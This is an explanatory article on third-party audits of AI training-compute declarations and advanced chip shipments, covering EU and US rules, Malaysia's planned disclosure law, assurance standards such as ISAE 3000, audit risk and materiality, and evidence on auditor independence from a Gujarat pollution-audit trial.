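# Third-party audits of AI compute declarations and chip shipments

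## Who declares compute and chip shipments, and to whom

A third-party audit of AI compute and chip shipments is an independent check on statements about how much computing power a company used to build an AI system, and about where the specialised chips that supply such power went after they left the factory. Governments increasingly require both kinds of statement. The European Union requires companies that train the largest AI models to declare how much computing power they used. The United States requires companies that export advanced chips to obtain licences, check their customers and file reports, and Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose how many chips they import. Accountants, emissions verifiers and nuclear inspectors have tested comparable statements for decades. Third-party audits barely exist for computing power, and the evidence on how they could work comes mostly from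 government checks, chip makers' own tools, research proposals and those older fields.

Regulators chose to track computing power partly because they can count it. A company needs thousands of chips to train a leading AI model, a handful of factories make those chips, and the amount of computation used to train a model gives a rough idea of what it will be able to do.

### Chips, computation and capacity

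An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first sold for video games. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones, including the H100 and H200. In a training run, thousands of these chips work together for weeks or months, repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside a model to improve its output. The chips are kept in data centres, buildings equipped with the necessary power, cooling and network links. Cloud providers rent out the use of their chips over the internet, while colocation operators rent out only space and power to tenants who bring their own machines.

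Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion of these per second for 16-bit numbers. Chips in a training run reach perhaps 40% of their rated speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data.

US export law rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

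A FLOP total therefore measures the work chips did over some period, while a TPP total measures how fast a set of chips could work, whether or not they are used. An auditor would check a FLOP total against logs of past jobs, and a TPP total against an inventory and the contracts that give customers access. The difference matters because the main European threshold is in FLOP (10^25) and the main American one is in TPP (12 million). TechCrunch put 12 million TPP at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, as reported by The Vanguard USA (2026), and the figures above give nearly the same number. At 40% of rated speed, 750 H100s would need almost thirteen months to perform 10^25 FLOP, and 8,000 would need 37 days.

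### What the two records contain

A compute declaration states how much computation a company used, on what hardware and for what purpose. Suppose that an invented developer, Northlake, trains a language model on 8,000 H100s in a Finnish data centre from 1 March to 9 May. Its declaration might give the model's name, those dates, the site, the type and number of chips, an average use of 40% of rated speed, the purpose of the model and a total:

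8,000 chips × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 70 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP

People outside Northlake can redo the multiplication in its declaration, but they cannot tell from it whether there were 8,000 chips or 12,000, or whether a second cluster did part of the work.

A chip-shipment record describes a movement of goods. Suppose Tarn Systems, a fictional Taiwanese server maker, sends 64 servers with eight H100s each to a cloud provider in Johor, Malaysia, in December 2026. The record would list the 512 chips, the serial numbers of the servers and perhaps of the chips, the export classification, the seller, the freight company, the buyer, the end user, the stated use, the US licence number and the delivery date. It would show that the chips were in Johor on that date, but it would not change if the cloud provider sold half the servers in March.

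### Where the records sit along the supply chain

A chip usually passes through six or seven companies between its design and its use by a distant customer. Each company keeps records for its own commercial reasons.

| Party | What it does | Records it typically keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Draws up the chip and sells it | Orders to the foundry, units sold, first buyers |
| Foundry | Prints the circuits on silicon wafers | Wafers started, usable chips per wafer, designer's identity |
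| Packaging and test company | Cuts, encloses and tests the chips | Units passed and scrapped, serial numbers |
| Server maker | Builds chips into servers | Which chip went into which server, buyer |
| Distributor | Resells and ships servers | Invoices, customs and licence papers, delivery address |
| Data centre operator | Houses and powers the servers | Tenants, rack positions, electricity use |
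| Cloud provider | Rents out the chips' computing power | Customer accounts, allocations, bills, job logs |
| Cloud customer | Trains or runs models | Training logs, purpose of each job |

The upper rows cover hardware and the lower rows cover its use, and the two sets of records rarely share an identifier. A foundry can state how many chips it made for a designer without knowing where any of them are now. A cloud customer may know exactly how much computation a training run took but not the serial numbers of the machines. To connect a model with a shipment, an auditor would need records from several companies, some of which compete with each other or are in different jurisdictions.

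US law already gives foundries a kind of checking role. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains a presumption created by the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with sufficiently advanced technology, the law treats it as a controlled data-centre chip unless the company can show otherwise. Since November 2026, companies have had fewer ways to do so. According to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026), the remaining ways depend on whether the chip's designer has "approved" or "authorized" status, so the foundry has to establish who is behind a design before shipping the chip.

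### The European duty to notify and document

The EU's 2024 AI Act contains the clearest duty to declare compute. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, which puts it in a class with extra safety duties. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will. Companies reserve chips before a training run starts, so the two-week period can begin well before training ends. Providers usually estimate the total, and the Commission's guidelines allow a 30% error margin.

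Providers of general-purpose models must also keep an up-to-date technical file that covers the computational resources used in training (the Act's example is the number of FLOP), the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this file to the Commission's AI Office on request, except for certain open-source models below the high-impact class. The Act does not require the file to include serial numbers or data centre addresses, which limits what an auditor could do with the file alone.

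Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests. The threat of fines gives providers a reason to declare compute carefully, but the Commission would still need an independent measurement to check their figures.

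### The American rule on remote access

US duties start with the chip and its exporter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, so it has been in force since 19 November 2026 while BIS still takes comments. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale cites earlier BIS guidance that selling computing capacity is not an export, because the user receives no goods, software or technology.

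Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for a company from a listed country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Macau and 24 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as being from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so the rule covers a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore. It also covers a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company.

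Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting capacity, because the rule counts "linked" data centres that share workloads as one pool. Two linked sites that each give the same Chinese customer 400 H100s provide about 12.7 million TPP together, though neither passes 6.4 million alone. If a data centre begins to serve such a customer above the threshold after delivery, the law treats that as a new transfer. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even to an owner who took no part in the original sale. Data centres that provided this much compute before the rule was published have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence.

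Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a note to the rule that requires exporters to obtain information on the data centre's checks of its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter is legally presumed to know of a prohibited use. Exporters must also keep records of those checks and tell recipients of unlicensed shipments that a later change of use may need authorisation, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). As a result, each company questions the next one down the chain and relies on what it chooses to disclose.

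Two licence exemptions carry reporting requirements. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS considers these countries at higher than normal risk of diversion (the movement of chips to unauthorised users, places or uses). Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, but the exporter must report the transactions to BIS every month. The other exemption covers computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users. The supplier must report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the diligence it performed. This report is the closest the rule comes to a compute declaration, though it covers capacity rather than FLOP performed. Katten warns that the rule's preamble seems to contradict this exemption, since it gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before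 they need a licence.

A January 2026 licensing policy lets BIS consider exports of certain less powerful chips to China case by case. One condition in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. An auditor would need both sets of sales records to check the declared ratio.

The November rule does not appear to require third-party audits, although BIS could presumably make one a condition of an individual licence. The rule's summary covers licences, customer diligence and reports, but does not mention an outside auditor. Neither does Katten's account of the compliance duties. It includes audit rights only as a term the firm recommends for contracts, alongside rights of suspension and termination. BIS can check export records itself, because US export regulations require companies to keep them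 for five years and produce them on request.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority, and notes that the agency had earlier backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed new legislation. If a court found that BIS lacked this authority, it could strike down the duty to count TPP per customer and leave the older controls on physical shipments in place.

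### Malaysia's planned disclosure

Malaysia is one of the five countries on the diversion list, and its plan would make data centres responsible for declarations. Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister for investment, trade and industry, announced on 12 November 2026 that the law would require data centres to disclose, among other things, their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import. In a later written reply to The Star, carried by The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), he narrowed the duty to GPUs under US export controls. The plan so far consists of these ministerial statements. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) described it as still under consideration, and the Digital Ministry, which is drafting the bill, expects to bring it to Parliament in 2027.

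Malaysia already controls the export and transit of high-performance US chips under requirements dating to July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), which relays the national news agency Bernama, reports that the minister justified going further by saying that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. An import count alone would not expose this because the chips did enter the country, so someone would have to check that they were still there.

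Electricity data could help a little, since a building that imported 10,000 GPUs but draws almost no power would warrant questions. But as Tom's Hardware argued in the same report, power use cannot show how many chips a site holds. The minister left open whether operators would have to give chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites.

The ministry also does not yet know who the Chinese customers of Malaysian data centres are. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that this was understandable because operators had never had to disclose this information, most had signed confidentiality agreements, and colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. The American rule presumes the worst of a data centre that cannot identify these customers.

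### Who does the checking

A self-declaration is a company's statement about itself that nobody else has checked. Compute is normally self-declared today, and the provider supplies both the EU notification and the technical file. Exporters declare chips in licence applications, customs papers and the new monthly reports, and Malaysian data centres would also declare them under the planned law.

In a supplier's check, a company examines its customer. The main legal example is now the American diligence duty, which covers both where chips go and how their computing power is used. Some suppliers go beyond the law. Nvidia has a software tool that can help locate its chips, and it told cloud partners to cap Chinese customers at 49% of new business, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Vanguard USA. The weakness of these checks is that the supplier earns money from the customer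 it is supposed to examine.

Governments inspect chip shipments. BIS officials make visits, called post-shipment verifications, to confirm that an exported item is at the declared location and is being used as declared. In November 2026, Malaysian agencies were also verifying the position of Speedmatrix, a local subsidiary of the Singapore company Megaspeed, after allegations that it may have helped channel Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Megaspeed said it took its export-control obligations extremely seriously. For compute, the Commission's powers concern documents and models, and the AI Act sets up no programme of visits to data centres to count chips or read job logs.

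A third-party audit needs a verifier other than the declaring company, its supplier or customer, or the authority. The AI Act does not require such an audit for training compute. It lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but they would act on the Commission's behalf. A company can hire an auditor voluntarily or accept one in a contract. For chip exports, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reported in July 2026 that no system existed for accrediting independent auditors.

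## What reasonable assurance and independence require

The European and American rules on compute prescribe no method for auditing a declared figure. An auditor today would have to borrow one, most likely from accountants, who have standards for checking non-financial information. The main standard is ISAE 3000, which is written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) and adopted country by country. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is the version for Malaysia, where data centres may soon have to declare their chips.

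The standard describes a job with three parties. A responsible party (here the provider) answers for the thing measured, a practitioner (the auditor) gathers evidence about it, and intended users (perhaps the European Commission or BIS) rely on the auditor's written conclusion. The auditor also needs criteria, which are the rules for measuring the thing, and users must be able to see them. For Northlake, the invented developer that declared 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the criteria would have to specify whether abandoned trial runs count towards the total, because otherwise two honest auditors could reach different totals from the same logs.

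A newer standard, ISSA 5000, covers sustainability reports and takes effect on 15 December 2026. It would suit a data centre's report on its electricity use or emissions, while a count of chips or FLOP would presumably stay under ISAE 3000. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), non-accountants may use the new standard if they follow equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. ISAE 3000 also allows non-accountants to use it. This matters for compute because few accountants can read a training log and few engineers have audit experience.

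### Reasonable and limited assurance

To give reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. It then states a positive opinion, for example that Northlake's declaration follows the counting rules in all material respects. An error is material if it is large enough to change a decision that relies on the declaration. To give limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether it noticed anything that suggests a material error. The IAASB describes reasonable assurance as "high but not an absolute level" and limited assurance as "substantially lower".

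Reasonable assurance requires more work than limited assurance. For limited assurance, an auditor might ask Northlake's engineers how they measured the 40% utilisation of their chips, and check that the quarterly electricity bill rose when training began. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would need to predict electricity use closely enough that a material error would create a noticeable gap between the predicted and billed amounts. The auditor would also study how Northlake produces its logs, and would probably ask the data centre's owner for separate records.

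Under ISAE 3000, limited assurance can range from a level just high enough to be meaningful to users to one just short of reasonable assurance. The auditor therefore has to summarise what it did, and readers cannot assume that two limited assurance reports involved similar work. An auditor can also give reasonable assurance on the number of chips but only limited assurance on how heavily they were used.

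The IAASB notes that most jurisdictions that are making sustainability assurance compulsory start with limited assurance and plan to move to reasonable assurance later. Regulators could phase in compute audits the same way. They would then need to use the word "audit" carefully, because in accounting it normally means a check of financial statements with reasonable assurance.

### Checks that give no assurance opinion

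In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the auditor agree on a list of steps in advance, and the auditor reports what it found at each step without drawing a conclusion. Suppose Tarn Systems, the fictional server maker that shipped 512 chips to Johor, asks an accountant to scan 60 serial numbers and compare them with the invoice. The accountant may truthfully report 60 matches, but those matches are no evidence about the other 452 chips if Tarn chose which 60 to show. In an assurance engagement, the auditor decides what to test and may have to test more if it finds something unexpected.

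Certification is confirmation by a body that a product, person or management system meets a published standard, usually for a fixed term. A certifier might confirm that a data centre has a sound process for tracking its hardware without counting any chips. Inspection is a direct examination of something at a particular time. Post-shipment verifications by BIS officials are inspections, and they can establish that chips were in a building on the day of the visit. An auditor could use a certificate or an inspection report as evidence, but would still have to judge whether the whole declaration was right.

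### The opinions an auditor can give

An auditor with enough evidence and no sign of material error gives an unmodified conclusion, often called a clean opinion. The conclusion stays clean even if the auditor adds a paragraph about something the provider disclosed that readers need to know, such as that Northlake estimated its figures for nine days when logging failed.

If the declaration contains a material error, the auditor gives a qualified or an adverse conclusion. In a qualified conclusion, the auditor accepts the declaration "except for" a stated problem. This would be appropriate if Northlake left out a late stage of training on a few hundred rented chips. If Northlake left out a second cluster as big as the first, the auditor would give an adverse conclusion, which rejects the whole declaration.

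An auditor may also lack the evidence to reach a conclusion. Suppose Northlake opens its Finnish site but refuses to show records for its other clusters. Under ISAE 3000, this is a scope limitation. Depending on how much the missing evidence could matter, the auditor either qualifies its conclusion or declines to give one, which is called a disclaimer. It can also withdraw where the law allows. If the auditor can see before it starts that the restrictions will lead to a disclaimer, it must refuse the job unless the law requires it to go ahead.

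Other rules make it harder for a provider to escape a bad result. The auditor may not agree to change the terms mid-audit without a reasonable justification, and it may not disregard evidence it has already collected. A provider can still ask at the outset for a narrower audit, covering only the Finnish cluster, but the auditor may then have to explain in the report that the audit does not cover Northlake's total. These rules help only if someone insists on seeing the report, since a provider with no duty to obtain an audit can go without one.

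### What an auditor tests

Auditors break a statement into separate claims, called assertions, and test each one. The usual assertions in financial audits apply fairly well to chips and compute.

| Assertion | Question about chips | Question about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Are the 512 chips really in Johor, and are they H100s? | Did the declared run on 8,000 chips take place? |
| Completeness | Did Tarn send this buyer other chips, perhaps through a reseller? | Did any cluster, trial run or later stage of training go uncounted? |
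| Accuracy | Are the chip models, serial numbers and TPP right? | Are the chip count, rated speed, utilisation and arithmetic right? |
| Timing | Did the exporter report the shipment in the correct month? | Did the work fall within the stated dates, and when did the provider learn that it would pass 10^25 FLOP? |
| Ownership | Who owns and controls the chips, and where is the ultimate parent company based? | For whom did the chips do the work? |

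Errors in a declaration can have legal consequences. If Northlake stated a utilisation of 20% instead of 40%, its declared total would fall to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, even with the same number of chips and days.

To test existence, an auditor picks items from the record and looks for them, for example by choosing serial numbers from Tarn's list and finding the machines. To test completeness, the auditor starts with machines or jobs it has found independently and checks whether they appear in the record, because sampling from the list of declared clusters cannot reveal an undeclared one.

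Whether existence or completeness matters more depends on what a dishonest provider would want to hide. A data centre that has secretly resold chips will claim to hold more than it does, so its auditor should concentrate on checking that the declared chips exist, much as a shop's auditor counts the stock. If a developer wants to stay below a compute threshold, it will declare too little, and the auditor should concentrate on whether the declaration is complete, as with a company's debts. Completeness is usually harder to test because the auditor must look for something nobody has disclosed.

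### How much risk the auditor must remove

Auditors often use a simple model to decide how much testing they need:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves a statement containing a material error. It is the product of three components. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises before anyone checks for it. Control risk is the chance that the provider's own checks fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. ISAE 3000 names the same three components but does not multiply them.

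Suppose Northlake's auditor aims for an audit risk of 5%. It puts inherent risk at 0.8, because the total depends on an estimated utilisation and on logs from thousands of machines. It puts control risk at 0.5, because a separate team at Northlake compares the logs with the data centre's bills and should catch about half of any material errors. The highest acceptable detection risk is then:

0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, or 12.5%

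If the auditor cannot trust Northlake's controls at all, control risk rises to 1 and detection risk must fall to 0.05 ÷ 0.8 = 0.0625. Lowering it that far would take about a third more items in a simple random sample.

However, more testing cannot always make up for weak controls. An auditor can recount chips without trusting the owner's inventory system, but cannot observe a training run that has already finished. Much of the evidence about that run comes from the provider's own logs, and if those logs are unreliable, reading more of them does not solve the problem. Under a general rule in ISAE 3000, an auditor who gives reasonable assurance must also test whether the relevant controls work if other tests cannot provide enough evidence on their own.

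### Why reasonable assurance is not a 95% guarantee

With an audit risk of 5%, more than 5% of clean opinions can be wrong. If inherent risk is 80% and control risk is 50%, 40 of every 100 declarations would reach the auditor with a material error. Tests with a detection risk of 12.5% would miss five of these. If the auditor refused a clean opinion to the other 35, it would give 65 clean opinions, of which five, or 7.7%, would be wrong.

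Where providers have no working controls, 80 of every 100 declarations would contain a material error. Tests with a detection risk of 6.25% would again miss five of these, but the auditor would now give only 25 clean opinions, so 20% of them would be wrong. The share would be 5% only if providers corrected every error the auditor found and then received clean opinions. A regulator that sees only clean opinions would therefore need to know how often auditors refuse them.

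The model's inputs are also uncertain. ISAE 3000 treats the assessment of these risks as a matter of professional judgement and says that the level of assurance cannot ordinarily be expressed as a number. Financial auditors can draw on long experience of how often company accounts are wrong, but no comparable record exists for compute declarations, so the 0.8 in the example is little more than a guess.

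Multiplying the three risks also assumes that they are independent of one another. That may be fair for honest mistakes, but a provider that wanted to hide a training run would weaken its own controls and prepare for the auditor's tests at the same time. The standard gives more ordinary reasons why assurance is never absolute: auditors test only some items, controls have limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

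### Independence on paper

The risk model assumes that an auditor reports what it finds. Accountants try to secure this through a code of ethics, which ISAE 3000 requires auditors to follow unless they are subject to rules at least as demanding. The code requires auditors to be independent in mind and in appearance, and lists five threats to their judgement. An auditor may have a financial interest in the result (self-interest), check its own earlier work (self-review), promote its client's cause (advocacy), grow too close to the client (familiarity) or come under pressure from it (intimidation).

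Auditors must reduce these threats to an acceptable level or turn down the work. But the code still allows a company to choose and pay its own auditor, as happens in most audit markets. This gives an auditor that wants to keep a client a reason to overlook problems. Few studies have measured how much difference this makes, but a randomised trial of environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, did.

### The Gujarat trial

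Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visits the plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in its air and waste water, and reports to both the plant and the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from serving a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, would cost roughly 40,000. The low price suggests that auditors often skipped some measurements.

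*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. It covered all 473 plants that qualified for audits in two industrial regions. A lottery placed 233 under the new system and left 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid it a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

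For comparison, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. There, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, a drop of 23 percentage points. The improvement held within firms that worked under both systems at once, which suggests that the change in incentives mattered more than which firms took part.

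Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, which about six months after the last audits averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The trial cannot show which change had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together. They expected the parts to depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would still win business. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee, accept a side payment from the plant and report whatever the plant wanted. The researchers also found some evidence, though not from the random assignment itself, that pay for accuracy helped in its own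 right.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. A chip count is similar to a pollution reading, because a second team can visit the same racks two weeks later, but for a finished training run, a second team could only reread the logs. The market for auditors would also be smaller. The Gujarat trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, and a regulator that assigned auditors at random would need a pool of firms able to check large data centres. Still, the trial is good evidence that certificates, term limits for auditors and threats of expulsion may not be enough if the audited company picks and pays its auditor.

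### A consultancy that discloses its roles

The few third-party roles that exist for AI data centres raise the same concern. *Verifying the Stack*, a white paper published by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal in July 2026, proposes building checks into AI data centres from the start and giving third-party overseers a permanent role. As proof that this works, it presents a set of AI chips in the Shaheen III supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university, and a computing framework at G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

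A footnote discloses that the consultancy's national security and technology practice is the third-party security consultant for the KAUST project, with the US Commerce Department's approval, and that the practice, while at another firm, helped design and set up the controlled environment behind G42's framework. The authors ask readers to weigh the analysis with this in mind. Under the accountants' code, this creates a self-review threat, because they assess arrangements they worked on, and a self-interest threat, because their proposal would create more demand for such work.

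The evidence in the paper's summary does little to remove these concerns. The summary reports that the KAUST machine ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026, that the project met the deadlines of the manufacturer, BIS and the university, and that G42 has produced well-regarded AI models. These facts suggest that strict controls need not slow a data centre down, but they do not show that anyone looked for diverted chips or unauthorised users and found none.

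Alvarez & Marsal calls the projects flagships that benefited from unusual conditions, including support from heads of state. It leaves the rules on accreditation and conflicts of interest for others to settle. The paper is useful as a practitioners' account, but an auditor with no part in either project would have to test whether the controls worked.

### Assurance levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for independent audits of AI developers. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for safety and security audits of leading AI companies. Compute is one source of evidence in these audits rather than their main subject, but what an auditor could establish about it differs sharply between levels.

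| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could establish about compute | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of the model, staff statements | Very little beyond what the company states | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated compute | Whether the sampled records support the company's account | About $1 million or more |
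| AAL-3, high | Several years; all systems, detailed logs and monitoring of compute use | Whether there were undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | Whether there were even relatively small hidden runs | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. They say that audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 cannot detect undisclosed training runs, and they expect that auditors at the lower levels will have to take claims about compute on trust. Confirming that a compute declaration is complete would therefore require something like AAL-3. Even an audit at that level would depend on compute accounting, which compares declared work with what the company's chips could have done, and on monitoring equipment that nobody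 had tampered with.

In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that with large investments AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

These levels only partly match the accountants' terms. AAL-1 is labelled "limited assurance", but according to the paper that defines it, such work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. If completeness needs AAL-3, an auditor probably cannot yet give reasonable assurance on everything a large developer has computed. It might be able to do so for a narrower claim, such as the number of chips in one building on one day.

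The proposal's independence requirements also get stricter at each level. AAL-2 auditors would have to spread their income across clients and wait a set period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay, as in Gujarat. The proposal also includes an accreditation scheme and a body to oversee the auditors. Some of its authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain business from more auditing, so it warrants the same test of independence as the consultancy's.

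### Whether state audit laws reach compute

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. The Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Each year, these developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance with the Act and assess their internal controls. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

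The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain each failure. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The Act's independence requirements are weaker than the Gujarat trial's. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must be an independent third party with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow generally accepted auditing standards. But the developer still hires the auditor, so an auditor that hopes to be rehired the next year has some reason to be lenient.

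The Illinois audit does not require an opinion on any compute figure. In the summary by Levi and colleagues, computing power appears only in the threshold that decides which models the Act covers. An auditor might look at training totals to check that a developer had published the required report for every covered model. However, the law firm Wilson Sonsini mentions only compliance with the Act's safety framework requirements, and if the audit is that narrow, it might not include even this check. A developer that wrongly put all its models below 10^26 operations would not have to hire an auditor, so the most consequential error in its compute figures could go unaudited.

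California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors. The register could help regulators keep track of auditors and act on complaints about them, but it would not require any company to have its compute figures audited.

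## How large an error matters

Suppose Northlake's auditor finds that the true total was 3% higher than the declared 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Whether this matters depends on who will use the figure and for what. An error is material if it would change a decision. According to the British standard on materiality, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025), a material error can be a single large mistake or several small ones added together, and its nature can matter as well as its size.

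An authority often uses a compute declaration to make a yes-or-no decision, whereas investors use company accounts to judge how much a share is worth, and a slightly lower profit makes it worth slightly less. Northlake's model would stay in the EU's high-impact class even if its true total were 40% lower, but an error of 1% could change the classification of a model declared at 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP.

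Financial auditors normally use their professional judgement to set the level above which an error counts as material. For public bodies, the Financial Reporting Council notes that legislators and regulators are often the main users of the accounts, and that the law influences what counts as material. Compute audits are closer to this case, which suggests that the authority should set the level, particularly where the provider chooses and pays the auditor.

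### Materiality, uncertainty, tolerance and threshold

Measurement uncertainty is the range in which the true value probably lies, given the measurement method. If Northlake's software records chip utilisation to within two percentage points, a reading of 40% means utilisation was between 38% and 42%. The declared total could then be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP without anyone making a mistake.

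A test tolerance is the gap an auditor accepts in a single test before following it up. For example, an auditor who predicts electricity use from job logs might investigate only if the bill differs from the prediction by more than 3%. Test tolerances have to be tighter than materiality because small errors missed in several tests can add up to a material one. Accountants therefore use a lower figure, called performance materiality, which leaves room for errors that nobody finds or corrects. The Financial Reporting Council gives no formula for how much lower it should be. The reduction depends partly on the errors that previous audits found, and compute auditors have no such history.

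A legal threshold is the amount at which a duty begins, such as 10^25 FLOP in the EU or 12 million TPP in the United States. A provider that truthfully declares an amount above the threshold has made no error.

EU law on greenhouse gas emissions distinguishes error from uncertainty. Companies must have an independent verifier check their emissions reports, and the European Commission (2025) defines a misstatement as an omission, misrepresentation or error, excluding the measurement uncertainty that the rules permit. If a compute audit used this definition and Northlake left out 400 rented chips, the auditor would have to record a misstatement, even though 400 is only 5% of Northlake's 8,000 chips and its total was already uncertain by about 5%.

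### A percentage of the total

Financial auditors usually start with a percentage of a benchmark that users of the accounts care about. The Financial Reporting Council gives the examples of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or spending for a non-profit organisation, though auditors may go higher or lower. At 5%, a manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of £20 million would have a materiality level of £1 million.

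The choice of benchmark would matter for chips too. Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, 3.4 times that of the H100. If a data centre with 900 H100s and 100 B300s loses 50 of the B300s, it loses 5% of its chips but almost 14% of its computing power.

For emissions, the law sets the percentage. The original text of the verification rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), sets the materiality level at 5% of a company's total reported emissions for small and medium-sized installations and 2% for the largest. Better Regulation's *Article 43p Materiality level* (2025) reproduces a similar rule for fuel suppliers, with a level of 5% up to 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year and 2% above that. A supplier with 500,000 tonnes can therefore be wrong by 25,000 tonnes before the error exceeds the level, while one with 600,000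 tonnes can be wrong by only 12,000. Above that threshold the allowance grows with size again, reaching 100,000 tonnes for a supplier with 5 million.

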